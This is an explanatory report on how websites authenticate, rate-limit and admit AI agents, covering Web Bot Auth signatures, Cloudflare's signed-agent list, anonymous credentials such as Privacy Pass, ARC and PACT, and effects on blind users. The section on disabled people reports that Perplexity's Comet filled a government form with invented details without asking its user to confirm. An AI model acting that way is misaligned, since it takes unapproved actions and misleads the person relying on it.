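| Signature-Agent | chatgpt.com | Where the site can find the public key |
| Signature-Input: signed parts | authority, method, path, signature-agent | The signature covers the site's domain, the type of request, the page's path and the field above |
| Signature-Input: created | 1754340838 | Seconds since the start of 1970, which gives 20:53:58 UTC on 4 August 2025 |
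| Signature-Input: expires | 1754344438 | One hour later |
| Signature-Input: keyid | otMqcjr17mGy… | A code calculated from the public key, which tells the site which key to use |
| Signature-Input: nonce | a random string | Lets a site reject a second request with the same string |
| Signature-Input: alg | ed25519 | The signature formula |
| Signature-Input: tag | web-bot-auth | The purpose of the signature |
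| Signature | a long string | The signature itself |

Anyone who gets hold of a signed request can send a copy of it. A copy of this one would work for a single page, for an hour at most. But the draft requires agents to sign only the domain, and a copy of a request signed that way would work for every page on the site until the signature expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry time of no more than 24 hours. According to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), Cloudflare suggests about a minute because it doesn't check whether a nonce has appeared before.

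The signature also doesn't cover what the agent submits in a form, unless the agent adds and signs a digest of the contents. A shop can therefore receive an order for three jackets with a valid signature that doesn't cover the quantity.

The standard is unfinished, and its format has changed. The latest draft requires agents to label the Signature-Agent address to show which signature it belongs to, since one request can carry several. But in June 2026, Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth* still called for the older format, and Cloudflare rejected signatures that used the new one.

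### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the sender held a private key matching a public key at the stated address. For chatgpt.com, this is enough to identify the operator, because OpenAI is known to run that domain. With an unfamiliar domain, the site learns only that the sender is the same party as last time. This is still useful, because if an agent has behaved well on 300 visits, the site can take that record into account on the 301st without knowing who runs the agent.

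A dishonest operator can drop a domain with a bad record and register another. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because they designed the standard for honest clients that want sites to recognise them. So valid signatures alone don't give a site a reason to trust a new domain.

A signature also doesn't prove good intentions. *Web Bot Auth and Know Your Agent*, from the bot-detection company DataDome, reports that people have used agents built on platforms from OpenAI, Perplexity and Meta to attack websites and create fake accounts. Cloudflare reached a similar conclusion about bots it had already approved, and its *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) describes a system for checking whether they keep following robots.txt and slow down when a site tells them they are sending too many requests.

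A signature also doesn't identify the user. Ticket resellers and ordinary fans who use the same agent send equally valid signatures.

Most web requests have no signature, and Meunier and Major warn that a missing signature is no evidence that a visitor is automated, human or hiding something. Security companies can be stricter. According to its *Bot Authentication*, DataDome by default blocks every automated request from a bot or agent it can't authenticate. It accepts other proof, such as a list of fixed IP addresses, but the operator has to arrange this with DataDome. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, recommends a "No signature, no entry" rule for agents that declare themselves, which means checking the operator's signature before acting on any important request.

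So a voluntary standard can become compulsory in practice for any agent that a site recognises as one.

### Who signs and who checks

Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth in May 2025, and companies began using it long before the IETF's working group adopted the draft on 1 September 2026. OpenAI signs ChatGPT agent's requests. Google signs some of its agent's requests, but it calls this experimental and advises sites to keep relying mainly on IP addresses. Amazon signs browser traffic from AgentCore, its cloud service for companies that build agents, although it turns outside agents away from its own shop.

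Meta started signing requests later, without announcing it. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Jérôme Segura of DataDome noticed signatures on some requests from Muse and one of Meta's crawlers starting around 12 October 2026. At the end of the month he was still seeing only a few signed requests, so DataDome had to keep using fingerprints to recognise the rest.

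Cloudflare, DataDome and Akamai all check signatures, but a valid signature doesn't guarantee entry with any of them. Akamai's *The new reality of automated traffic* explains that a site can admit, challenge, delay or block a verified agent.

DataDome says 80% of agents don't properly declare themselves. The company sells tools to detect such agents, so the figure deserves some caution, but it fits with Segura's observation that signatures are still rare on Meta's traffic.

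### Getting onto Cloudflare's list

Cloudflare's approval matters more than most because so many sites use its network. In August 2025 it created a category called "signed agents". Lee explained that users must generally direct a signed agent, the service it runs on must sign its requests in a way Cloudflare can check, and the agent must follow Cloudflare's policy. The first members were ChatGPT agent, the remote-browser companies Browserbase and Anchor Browser, and Goose, an open-source agent from the payments company Block.

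Under the IETF draft, a site can check a signature from an operator it has never heard of, but Cloudflare counts an agent as verified only after its operator has registered. To register, the operator fills in a form and gives the address of its key directory. The application status page shows whether Cloudflare has accepted or rejected an agent but not why, so a rejected operator has to ask the support team.

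Membership doesn't improve an agent's bot score, but it lets site owners make an exception. Lee wrote that customers on Cloudflare's Enterprise plan would soon be able to set a single rule for all signed agents, as they already could for search engines and other verified bots.

Cloudflare's *Signed agents* also lists grounds for removing an operator, including unpatched security flaws and traffic that doesn't match the stated purpose. If an organisation commits repeated violations, Cloudflare may remove every bot and agent it runs. People who use a company's shopping agent could then lose access because of how the company's crawler behaves.

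### Large operators and small ones

The main objection to this system is that it makes Cloudflare a gatekeeper. Balázs Nemethi, writing for Agent Community in August 2025, described a central list that an operator can join only by applying, meeting the policy and having enough traffic. Cloudflare also removed an entry when its traffic went quiet and restored it when the traffic returned. Nemethi accepted that this was useful quality control for Cloudflare's customers, but thought it was gatekeeping for the rest of the web.

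A January 2025 version of Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy* required bots to make more than 1,000 requests a day across several domains. An agent that runs on someone's home server and makes 200 requests a day would not have qualified, however well it behaved. Cloudflare said it needed enough traffic to find a bot in its samples. This reason is weaker for signed agents because a signature identifies an agent from its first request, although judging the agent's conduct still takes some traffic.

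Defenders of signing can reply that the standard doesn't depend on Cloudflare. Anyone with a domain can publish a key, and any site can check signatures and keep its own list. In October 2025, Cloudflare published a format for lists of key directories, which a group of libraries or universities, for example, could use to vouch for small agents. Site owners who use Cloudflare can ask it to switch off its own verification and then check signatures themselves.

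Most site owners will probably never use those options, because they bought a security service to avoid judging visitors one by one. Many will leave its settings alone, so a list that the standard doesn't require will block the person with a home server.

Running your own agent also creates a privacy problem. The signature of a hosted agent with 100,000 users shows only that the visitor is one of them, but an agent that has one user and signs with its own domain gives every site the same identifier for that person. For this reason, Meunier and Major warn against keys that belong to a particular person. Someone who runs their own agent can sign its requests and be easy to track, or leave them unsigned and risk being blocked.

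Signing is difficult for a different reason when a large company's agent runs locally. The company can't put its private key into every copy of the program, because any user could extract the key and sign whatever they liked. It could instead keep the key on its own server and have each copy request signatures. But the server would then receive the domain of every site the agent visited, and some people choose a local agent to keep that information private.

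### When a key leaks

A thief who steals an operator's private key can sign requests as that operator. Every site that admits the operator's agents will then admit the thief too, and any abuse will count against the operator and its users.

The standard has no way to cancel a key immediately. The operator can only remove it from the key directory and wait for sites to fetch the new version. In the draft's example, a site may save the directory for 24 hours. If the operator discovers that a key was stolen and removes it at noon, the thief may still get into some sites until noon the next day. A short expiry time on signatures doesn't help, because the thief can make new signatures with the stolen key.

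The operator can tell sites to refresh the directory every hour, which cuts the longest delay to an hour but makes sites fetch the file 24 times as often. Sites' saved copies also run out sooner if the operator's website goes down. Sites then can't verify any of the operator's agents and may block all of its users at once.

Even so, stealing a well-guarded key is much harder than copying a User-Agent header, which takes one line of code.

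### Acting against one user

Signing gives a hosted agent a reputation that all its users share, much as customers behind one internet address share that address's record. Google's team expected bad users to "drag down operator reputation". The team wanted sites to be able to tell users apart without learning who they are, so that sites wouldn't "penalize everyone for the bad actions of a few".

In its November 2026 position paper on agents, Cloudflare presented a tool for this called a Hashed User ID. According to Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection (Early Access)*, the company puts the username from a user's login through a hash function, the kind of one-way formula that Anubis also uses, to make a code that is different for each website. The site can then see what that user has been doing and block the code.

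If a few of an agent's users abuse a shop, the shop can block their Hashed User IDs and keep serving the agent's other users. The abusers may get back in by opening new accounts.

The tool depends on login details, so it presumably can't tell apart users who read a site without logging in, and scrapers rarely need an account. In June 2026 it was available only to large customers who paid for Cloudflare's advanced bot management, and they had to switch it on.

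Cloudflare's *Verified bots* says the company is also testing a header that passes on information about the end user, which can include their original IP address. It calls the underlying problem "transitive trust": a site may trust an agent's operator but not everyone who uses the agent. With the header, an American whose agent ran in Frankfurt could get into sites that refuse European visitors. But people with badly rated addresses would again face the problems those addresses cause, and people who use an agent to hide their address would lose that protection.

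Any identifier for users can be used to track them. Cloudflare replies that each site gets a different code for the same user, so two shops can't compare their lists to find shared customers. Users still have to trust Cloudflare, which creates all the codes, not to link a user's codes across sites.

Separate codes also help abusers. Someone banned from one shop can move on to the next, and each shop has to discover the abuse for itself. With a single code for all sites, a ban could apply everywhere, even when an innocent person was banned by mistake. The code would also link that person's visits to a pharmacy, a bank and a dating site. Anonymous tokens are meant to avoid this choice by letting users prove their good standing without a lasting identifier.

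Google's team suggested another approach, in which a site reports an abusive visit to the agent's operator and the operator deals with the user. The site never needs to know who the user was. But this gives the operator a lot of power. If a shop wrongly reported a user, that user could lose the agent altogether, and with it access to every other site the agent could open.

### Proving what the user allowed

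Even if a shop knows which operator and which customer are involved, it doesn't know what the customer asked for. Passing on a permission, such as "buy one medium jacket for up to $80", is called delegation, and the IETF draft doesn't cover it. In one of the draft's examples, Alice's agent works through another company's remote browser, and both sign the request. The signatures prove that the browser passed on a request from Alice's agent, but not that the agent had authorised the browser to act for it, let alone that Alice had approved the purchase.

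Cloudflare's position paper announced a coalition called Trusted Agent Delegation, which will take its proposals to the IETF. Rijo reports that the announcement didn't name the members. The paper also sets out a four-level scale of user identity. How much a site needs to know about a user's identity does depend on the task, from nothing for checking a shop's opening hours to a great deal for moving money out of a bank account.

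The proposals rest on what Cloudflare calls the Intermediation Principle, which says that an agent acting for a user should not change the user's business relationship with a site or anyone's responsibility for security. On this view, a shop's ban on a customer should also apply to the customer's agent, and a customer in good standing should get the usual service through an agent. The principle gives less clear guidance on advertising. A publisher could argue that its relationship with readers includes showing them ads, so an agent that removes the ads violates the principle, while a reader could answer that readers never had to look at the ads.

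Cloudflare argues that sites will soon have little choice but to deal with intermediaries. A site can ask a few VPN users to switch off their VPNs, but it couldn't ask visitors to switch off their agents if most of them used one. Cloudflare didn't say when agents would make up most of the traffic.

Card companies have a more immediate need for proof, because they handle the disputes when a purchase goes wrong. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay both use Web Bot Auth to identify agents registered with a payment network, according to Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce*. Both help shops distinguish registered shopping agents from malicious bots. A home-made agent may be missing from the payment network's list, as it may be from other lists.

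Loosemore suggests checking permissions too, but doesn't want organisations to rely on them. Some agents work in the customer's own browser and look exactly like the customer, so they will never present a signature or a permission. He therefore recommends safeguards on the action itself, such as a spending cap, a fresh confirmation before anything irreversible, a receipt, and a way to undo the result. These protect the customer whether a person, a legitimate agent or a hijacked one took the action, and they don't require the site to block agents it can't identify.

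### Does a signed agent get in more often?

Signing helps an agent get into sites that want to admit honest agents, but it also makes the agent easier to block at sites that want to refuse all of them. Amazon, for example, can block Muse's signed requests with a simple rule and no risk of stopping a human customer by mistake. DataDome and Cloudflare describe signing as a way to give good agents smoother access, but Lee's announcement of the signed-agents programme contained no figures on how often members got in. We also can't tell whether signing improves access from the number of companies that do it, since an operator may sign to be transparent or to protect its name from impostors.

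A simple model shows what the answer depends on. Consider only the sites that check signatures, because signing makes no difference elsewhere. Suppose that a share w of them welcome honest agents and the others refuse every agent they recognise. A signed agent then gets into a share w of the sites. If the agent doesn't sign, each site's detector spots it with probability d, and both kinds of site block it as a suspicious bot. An unsigned agent therefore gets into a share 1 − d of the sites, and signing improves access when:

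w > 1 − d

The table uses invented numbers for two agents, in a world where 60% of the sites welcome agents.

| | Hosted agent | Local agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a detector spots it if it doesn't sign | 90% | 15% |
| Sites it can enter without signing | 10% | 85% |
| Sites it can enter if it signs | 60% | 60% |

The hosted agent has much to gain from signing, but the local agent would lose access to a quarter of the sites if it signed. This difference may partly explain why most known signers run their agents in the cloud. The 15% figure is close to the result of Wang and colleagues, who found that Cloudflare's detection caught one of their seven agents, five of which ran locally.

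Some of the extra sites that an unsigned local agent can enter have owners who don't want it there, so its operator risks a lawsuit like Amazon's against Perplexity, and its users risk losing their accounts. Signing would become the better choice if detectors improved enough to spot the local agent half the time, because without signing it could then enter only 50% of the sites.

The share of sites that welcome agents matters just as much. If it fell from 60% to 5%, even the hosted agent would do better if it didn't sign its requests, so its operator would have a reason to stop identifying it.

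## Can a client prove good conduct without saying who it is?

Signed requests identify an agent's operator, but a website that wants to stop one abusive user still has to track users or penalise all of them. Cryptographers have worked since the 1980s on another option, in which the client carries a credential that proves something about its conduct, such as having stayed within a limit, without revealing whose credential it is.

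### Two properties out of three

Cloudflare argues that a system for controlling access can have only two of three properties, which are being decentralised, anonymous and accountable. In a decentralised system, no single body decides who takes part. In an accountable one, misuse has consequences for whoever is responsible.

The web is decentralised and anonymous by default, so a blocked visitor can open a new account with a clean record. Logging in through an account at another company adds accountability, but that company learns which sites the person uses. Cloudflare thinks combining anonymity with accountability probably requires a body that sets and enforces rules, and it knew of no widely used system that offered both to the same party. The closest precedent it found was the system of certificates that prove a website's identity. Companies that issue them carelessly face consequences,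 but the system holds websites accountable, not their visitors.

Cloudflare offers no proof that all three properties can't coexist. Several older designs for banning an abuser who stays anonymous provide a partial test.

Johnson, Kapadia and colleagues designed Nymble in 2007 so that a site like Wikipedia could ban a Tor user without learning who it was. The user contacts one organisation without Tor and gets a pseudonym based on their IP address. They then take the pseudonym to a second organisation through Tor and get a day's supply of tickets for one website. Each ticket is valid for a few minutes, and the website can't link one ticket to another. If somebody vandalises a page at 14:00, the site reports the ticket and receives a key it can use to recognise the same user's tickets for the rest of the day, but the user's earlier visits stay anonymous. However, the two organisations could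 identify users by combining their records.

BLAC, which Tsang, Au and colleagues published the same year, needs no organisation with that power. The site keeps a list of tickets from abusive visits, and each visitor's software proves that it produced none of them, without revealing anything more. The number of checks grows with the list, so 10,000 banned tickets mean 10,000 checks for every visitor. Someone must also make sure that each person enrols only once, because an abuser who enrolled again would escape the ban.

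TorPolice (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2017) divides control among several authorities, which give anonymous passes to Tor users who have solved a CAPTCHA or used up some other scarce resource. Each website sets its own limits on what pass holders may do. This slows abusers more than it bans them, since anyone who pays people to solve CAPTCHAs can get more passes.

So anonymity and accountability can coexist, at least in research designs. Decentralisation is harder because each design relies on something an abuser can't easily get more of, and somebody has to check that the client has it. TorPolice shows that several organisations can do the checking, so the trilemma looks more like a trade-off than a strict rule. Cloudflare itself considers decentralisation "mandatory on the open Web" and is trying to build a system with all three properties, though it admits it doesn't fully know how.

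### How a blind signature works

Privacy Pass is the best-established system of anonymous tokens. Researchers first developed it to spare Tor users some of Cloudflare's CAPTCHAs. It has four roles. The client is the visitor's browser or agent. An attester checks something about the client, such as whether it has solved a CAPTCHA. An issuer that trusts the attester signs tokens for the client. The website accepts tokens from issuers it trusts. One company can fill several of these roles.

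The issuer signs each token without seeing it, as someone could sign a sheet of paper through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. A small example with RSA, a common signature method, shows how. The issuer's public key is n = 33 and e = 3, and its private key is d = 7. The issuer signs a number by raising it to the power 7 and taking the remainder after dividing by 33, written "mod 33". Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power 3, mod 33, which should give back the original number.

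1. The client chooses a message, 5, and a random blinding factor, 2. It keeps both secret.
2. It multiplies the message by the cube of the blinding factor: 5 × 8 = 40, and 40 mod 33 = 7. It sends 7 to the issuer.
3. The issuer signs what it received: 7⁷ mod 33 = 28. It sends 28 back.
4. The client removes the blinding factor by dividing by 2. In arithmetic mod 33, this means multiplying by 17, because 2 × 17 = 34, which leaves 1. The result is 28 × 17 = 476, and 476 mod 33 = 14.
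5. The client later shows a website the message 5 and the signature 14. The website calculates 14³ = 2,744, and 2,744 mod 33 = 5, so the signature is valid.

The issuer saw 7 and 28, but never 5 or 14. Even if the website passes the token on to the issuer, the issuer can't match it to this exchange, because a client with the message 8 and the blinding factor 14 would also have sent 7. Real keys have more than 600 digits, because anyone could work out this example's private key in moments. Real clients also hash the message first, which prevents people from choosing a signature and calculating a message to fit it.

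The mathematics hides only the link between the two numbers. Cloudflare warns that a site may still connect visits through IP addresses, cookies, accounts or timing. If a client spends a token a second after getting it, the timing alone may link the two events.

### Where tokens are in use

Cloudflare has accepted Privacy Pass tokens since 2019 and now handles billions of them a day, mostly for privacy relays, which hide people's IP addresses. Apple also uses the tokens to check that people are entitled to use its Private Relay and its cloud AI service, and the search company Kagi does the same for its subscribers' searches. Neither company's check links people's activity to their identity (Mozilla, 2026). Mozilla thinks these systems work partly because a few organisations agreed in advance on who would issue and accept tokens, but the open web has no such agreement.

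Each token works once, so a client needs 100 tokens for 100 visits. If it begins misusing a site on its second visit, it still has 98 tokens, and nobody can revoke them because nobody can tell which ones they are. The issuer could invalidate every token it has signed, but honest clients would lose theirs too.

Tokens also reveal who issued them. A token from a dating site shows that its holder has probably used the site, and a full list of a person's token issuers could serve as a fingerprint. New issuers have trouble getting established because websites have no private way to report which issuers' tokens led to abuse.

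### A limit or a balance

Two newer kinds of credential address the first two problems. With Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC), a client contacts the issuer once and can then make many unlinkable visits, up to a fixed limit. *privacypass* (2025), the minutes of a July internet standards meeting, records that the cryptography enforces this limit for each client.

Suppose the limit is 100 visits. For each visit, the client's software produces a tag by combining a secret in the credential with an unused number from 1 to 100. It also proves that the number is in that range without revealing it. The tags look random, so the site can't link them. On a 101st visit, the client would have to reuse a number, which would produce a tag the site had already received.

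Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) are credentials that hold a hidden balance. On each visit, the client proves that its balance is high enough and gives up its credential. The site returns a new credential with the same, a higher or a lower balance, but never learns the amount. According to *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for ACT* (2025), a site can end a session by declining to return a credential.

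| | Privacy Pass token | ARC | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | One per token | Up to a fixed limit | As long as the site keeps returning a credential |
| What a site can do about misuse | Wait for the tokens to run out | Wait for the client to reach the limit | Keep the credential |
| Several visits at once | Yes | Yes | One at a time per credential |

ACT's advantage comes with drawbacks for agents. An agent that wants to compare 20 products in one shop can't open all 20 pages at once with a single credential, because it has to wait for each replacement. If the connection drops before the replacement arrives, the agent may have no credential left to present.

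A site also has to notice the misuse while it has the credential. If a shop finds out a week later that an order was fraudulent, it can't cancel the buyer's credential, because it can't tell which credential is the buyer's. BLAC can ban people that late, which is one reason it needs much more computation.

Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) proposed using such credentials to limit agents' requests without tracking their users. Around the same time, Samuel Schlesinger of Google reported in *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration* that Google and Cloudflare were both exploring ACT for this purpose. ARC is further along as a standard and was already a draft of the IETF's Privacy Pass working group in May 2026, according to an IETF agenda (2026).

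### Private Access Control Tokens

On 22 June 2026, Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify announced Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), a plan to bring these ideas to the whole web. PACT is different from Apple's Private Access Tokens, which have been in use since 2022. Mozilla argues that bots do harm by acting at a scale no person could match, so a site needs to know only that a visitor is within its limit and can't easily start over with a new identity, not who the visitor is.

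In PACT, an organisation that already knows a user, which Mozilla calls an Anchor, can vouch for them. It might know that the user pays for a subscription, has an account in good standing, or has a verified phone number. Mozilla's *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era* gives the example of a VPN company. If the company vouched for each subscriber separately, a site could limit one subscriber without blocking everyone else at the same IP address.

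The system would work like this:

1. The VPN company gives a subscriber's browser a few endorsements, which are single-use tokens.
2. The subscriber visits a shop for the first time. The shop's Moderator, which sets and enforces its limits, asks for a credential. The Moderator may be the shop itself or a service that many sites share.
3. The browser exchanges an endorsement for a credential. It proves that the endorsement came from one of the Anchors the Moderator trusts, but not which one.
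4. The browser presents the credential on later visits. The Moderator raises or lowers the hidden balance according to how the visitor behaves, as with ACT.

A Moderator that covers many sites can act against an abuser on all of them without connecting the person's visits to a pharmacy, a bank and a dating site. Cloudflare's Hashed User IDs, which differ from site to site, can't do this. But if the Moderator penalizes someone by mistake, the penalty also applies on every site it covers.

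Hiding the Anchor protects privacy, but it means a Moderator can't give more initial access to someone whose bank vouched for them than to someone with only an email account, since that would reveal which kind of Anchor was involved. In practice, everyone starts with the level of access that suits the weakest Anchor and gains more through good behaviour.

PACT is a design that nobody could yet use at the end of July 2026 (Manic, 2026, *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet*). Trouton (2025), a Google employee, proposed discussing it with a W3C group in December 2025, and engineers drew up an outline at a workshop in Cloudflare's London office the following May. Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026), who work for Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare, set out the details under a new name on 6 July in *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*. A companion draft, *MoLE Protocols*, contains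 the cryptography. Both drafts are individual submissions without IETF endorsement, although the IETF has opened a mailing list for the work.

### How an agent would carry a credential

Schlesinger (2026) reported from the May workshop that the group counted AI agents in browsers as user agents, the traditional term for browsers and other software that acts for a person. The group's top priority was reducing obstacles for users, so it applied this aim to agents too.

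The July architecture describes two arrangements. In one, the agent presents its user's own credential. The site judges the agent by the user's standing and can't tell from the credential whether a person or an agent is visiting. If the agent makes too many requests, the user's balance falls, so the user has a reason to choose a well-behaved agent.

In the other arrangement, agents have their own Anchors. Mozilla suggests that an agent's operator could vouch for its agents the way a VPN company vouches for its subscribers. A site could then treat agents differently from people, for example by giving agents a lower limit or refusing their Anchors.

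A user's own credential works well for a local agent, which runs in or beside the browser where the credential is stored. With a hosted agent, the user would have to send the credential to the operator's computers, so operators might prefer to vouch for their own agents. A hosted agent that starts each task in a fresh browser would also lose any reputation it had earned, unless the operator saved its credentials between tasks.

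Having an agent carry its user's credential could particularly help people who run their own agents, since signing requests makes these people easy to track. With PACT, they could rely on a phone company or newspaper subscription that has nothing to do with AI. *Building an open Agentic Internet*, by Galilee, Papper and Galloni, describes Cloudflare's version of the same idea, in which a site that knows someone from logins or purchases vouches for them by issuing a token that their agent presents to other sites.

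A credential still wouldn't guarantee entry. Schlesinger and colleagues describe it as one input among several, so a site could combine it with other signals, such as a data-centre address or an agent's typing pattern, and refuse the visit. It also wouldn't be enough for a bank, because it doesn't show what the customer approved, and one unauthorised transfer can do serious harm without exceeding any reasonable limit on requests.

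### Who gets to vouch

The blog rud.is (2026) published a detailed critique of PACT the day after the announcement. It accepts that the cryptography is sound but objects that nobody had settled who may issue tokens. In its view, PACT's backers have commercial reasons to keep the number of issuers small. Google's advertising business benefits when people are logged in, Microsoft sells identity services, and Cloudflare hosts AI agents while helping sites decide which visitors to trust. The blog calls for many independent issuers, a process for approving them and a way to appeal a refusal.

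The July drafts, published two weeks later, address part of this. Any website could be an Anchor, and each Moderator would choose which Anchors to trust. A Moderator could try a less reliable Anchor at low risk, because the Moderator could reduce a credential's balance after any misuse. There would be no approval process and no appeal, so anyone an Anchor turned down would have to find another.

Other parts of the design favor large organisations. Because all users start at the level of the weakest Anchor, a Moderator can offer more generous access by dropping weak ones. Browser makers may also refuse to use an Anchor's endorsements until enough people have them, since a group of 20 is too small to keep a person anonymous. That is a sensible privacy rule, but it would keep a small library or club from vouching for its members.

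Size helps Moderators too. Suppose an abuser can make 50 requests before losing a credential. If 100 sites have separate Moderators, an abuser with a credential for each can make 5,000 requests in total. If the sites share one Moderator, an abuser with a single credential can make only 50. Schlesinger and colleagues acknowledge this advantage of scale as a remaining risk. Site owners therefore have a security reason to choose the same few companies, even though the standard would let them choose anyone.

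In *CAPTCHA successor Privacy Pass has no easy answers for online abuse*, Mozilla found a direct tension in the earlier system between privacy and open participation, because token providers have to be widely trusted but an open web shouldn't restrict who can become one. Hiding the Anchor eases this tension because users don't need to trust the Anchor as much. But the site then can't see which Anchor vouched for an abuser, and Mozilla admits that cautious sites may respond by trusting only well-known Anchors.

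Its remedy is to measure abuse for each Anchor without identifying any visitor. The browser splits a report into two random-looking numbers and sends them to two separate organisations. Neither number means anything alone, but each organisation can add up the thousands it receives, and the two totals combined show how much abuse came through each Anchor. The section on this feedback in the July architecture is still a placeholder.

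### Visitors without a token

Some visitors would have no Anchor to vouch for them. The examples in rud.is include archives, RSS readers, security researchers who scan the internet, Tor users, and people whose old devices or unusual browsers can't take part. Mozilla replies that these visitors could still get a credential by solving a CAPTCHA or creating an account, so they would be no worse off than today.

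That holds only if sites keep treating visitors without tokens as they do now. The blog predicts a "ratchet", in which each site becomes slightly more suspicious of these visitors as tokens spread, until a token is necessary in practice although nobody decided to require one. Arithmetic supports the prediction. Suppose a site has 950,000 legitimate visitors and 50,000 abusive ones, and no abuser has a token.

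| Legitimate visitors with a token | Legitimate visitors without one | Abusers' share of visitors without a token |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 855,000 | 6% |
| 50% | 475,000 | 10% |
| 95% | 47,500 | 51% |
| 99% | 9,500 | 84% |

A person without a token behaves the same way in every row. At 10% adoption, blocking everyone without a token would be absurd, because 94% of them are legitimate. At 99%, it would look like a good way to stop abuse, and it would shut out only 1% of the site's legitimate visitors.

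The blog calls for a promise that sites will never penalise visitors for lacking a token and will only speed up those who have one. The distinction between penalising some visitors and speeding up others would be hard to enforce, because a site could give everyone a CAPTCHA and let token holders skip it. Visitors without tokens would then be in the same position as if the site had singled them out.

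### Token farms

Tokens that get a visitor past a block are worth money, so people will try to collect and sell them. Schlesinger and colleagues give a formula for the damage. If an abuser can make X requests before losing a credential and has E endorsements, they can make X × E requests in total. With 50 requests per credential and four endorsements, that is 200. A scraper that wanted a million pages would need 20,000 endorsements, which would cost $2,000 at an invented price of ten cents each.

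Anchors can keep E low by giving each user few endorsements, and Moderators can keep X low by reacting quickly. Under these measures, honest people may also run out of endorsements, or get too little initial access for an errand that takes 60 pages.

Anonymity also makes it safer to sell endorsements. A VPN subscriber with two endorsements left at the end of the month can sell them to a scraper, and neither the VPN company nor the Moderator can trace the abuse back to the subscriber. The feedback system would show only that the company's endorsements led to more abuse than others. Moderators might then drop the company as an Anchor, and all of its honest subscribers would lose its endorsement, much as people who share an IP address with an abuser can be blocked along with the abuser.

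Someone who stole an Anchor's signing key could do the same on a larger scale, producing unlimited endorsements until Moderators stopped trusting that Anchor.

### Device attestation

The obvious defense against farming is to tie endorsements to something expensive, such as a phone. Device attestation uses hardware controlled by the manufacturer to verify a device and sometimes the software it runs. Apple's Private Access Tokens already rely on it. An Apple device proves that it is genuine and receives a limited supply of single-use tokens, so a scraper would have to buy more devices to get more tokens. This is an advantage over email accounts, which cost almost nothing. But attestation doesn't show that a person is present, because someone can use software to operate a rack of genuine phones.

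Google proposed a broader version for the web, Web Environment Integrity, in 2023. An attester would have vouched for a visitor's device, operating system and browser, and each website could then have decided which combinations to accept. Critics objected that this gave device makers and websites control over which software people could use. Mozilla points out that building a new browser would have become almost impossible if sites had adopted lists of approved browsers. A shop could have excluded browsers with built-in agents by leaving them off its list. Google abandoned the proposal the same year after a public outcry.

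PACT's supporters say they want to avoid this outcome. Mozilla rejects both Google's proposal and Apple's tokens because they give manufacturers control, and it argues that subscriptions, phone numbers and established accounts are scarce enough. The test Cloudflare proposes is whether anyone, anywhere, can build their own device and browser, use any operating system, and still get access to the web. Cloudflare writes that "we should stop" if attestation by particular manufacturers becomes the only signal that works.

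The critics at rud.is expect PACT to end up relying on device checks anyway. An Anchor can limit endorsements per person only if it can recognise the same person again, and a hardware identifier is harder to duplicate than an account. If people farm accounts successfully, Moderators will prefer Anchors that check devices. The July architecture lets Anchors vouch on any basis and lets Moderators choose any Anchors, so a site could accept only endorsements from device makers without breaking a rule. An agent on a rented server, or on a home computer running Linux, would then need to use an endorsement from its user's phone, if the phone's manufacturer allowed that.

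## Who loses when agents are kept out?

Even with standards and credentials, some websites will still block some people's agents. How much those people lose depends on what they needed the agent for. Someone who wanted to save ten minutes can do the task by hand, but people who can't use the page without help may lose the service altogether.

### Disabled people

Many websites work badly with screen readers. Deque's *For your business to thrive in the agentic AI era* cites a 2026 count in which 95.9% of home pages had accessibility faults that software could detect. Many of these faults are minor, so the figure doesn't show how many sites blind people can't use.

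A page can also be technically accessible and still leave out what a blind shopper needs. *Accessibility and the agentic web* (Watson, 2025) describes a jumper that a British shop listed as black, cotton, long-sleeved and crew-necked. Watson, who is blind, couldn't tell whether it was ribbed, how long it was or how thick. She found out that it was a man's jumper only through Innosearch, a service that searches 500,000 online shops. Its agent can filter products by feature and fill a basket, but it leaves the checkout to the customer.

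For *Toward Independent Online Shopping of the Visually Impaired Through Voice-based Computer-Using Agent* (2026), Shin, Oh and colleagues asked 12 Koreans with little or no sight to shop through OpenAI's Operator. All 12 asked it for popular products and summaries of reviews. Sighted shoppers get much of this information by glancing at a page. The participants also worried that they couldn't check Operator's descriptions.

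Agents can fail these users even when no website blocks them. Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Are We There Yet?*, gave eight blind people an agent for three weeks. It completed 52.5% of their 1,258 commands. The study used desktop programs such as Word and a model that newer ones outperform, so it is weak evidence of how well agents work on websites today. Colazzo and Anzillotti (2026), in *“Zooming In” on Agentic Web Browsers as Assistive Technologies*, watched a man with low vision use Perplexity's Comet. He liked how easily he could talk to it, but it filled in a form on a government website with invented details without asking him to confirm them. A blind user might not notice such a mistake, so some safeguards against agents protect disabled people too.

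The most direct evidence of blocking comes from a few forum posts. Stephen (2025), in *Holy Mary mother of everything!*, told other blind people that ChatGPT's agent had spent hours designing a website for him. In the replies, a user called Tara reported that the agent wouldn't tick a CAPTCHA box on audiogames.net. It let her take over its remote browser, but neither of her two screen readers could reach the box. She didn't say whether she could have ticked it in her own browser. The agent also refused to open Amazon for her, although another user had got it to add products to an Amazon basket.

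It is sensible for an agent to hand CAPTCHAs to its user, because this respects the website owner's wishes, but Tara's experience shows that users can't always solve them. Blind people may also have fewer agents to switch to if a site blocks theirs. A specialist interviewed for Double Tap's *ChatGPT Atlas Accessibility* found OpenAI's Atlas browser almost unusable with a screen reader and Comet more promising. A site that blocks Comet may therefore block the only agent that works for a blind customer.

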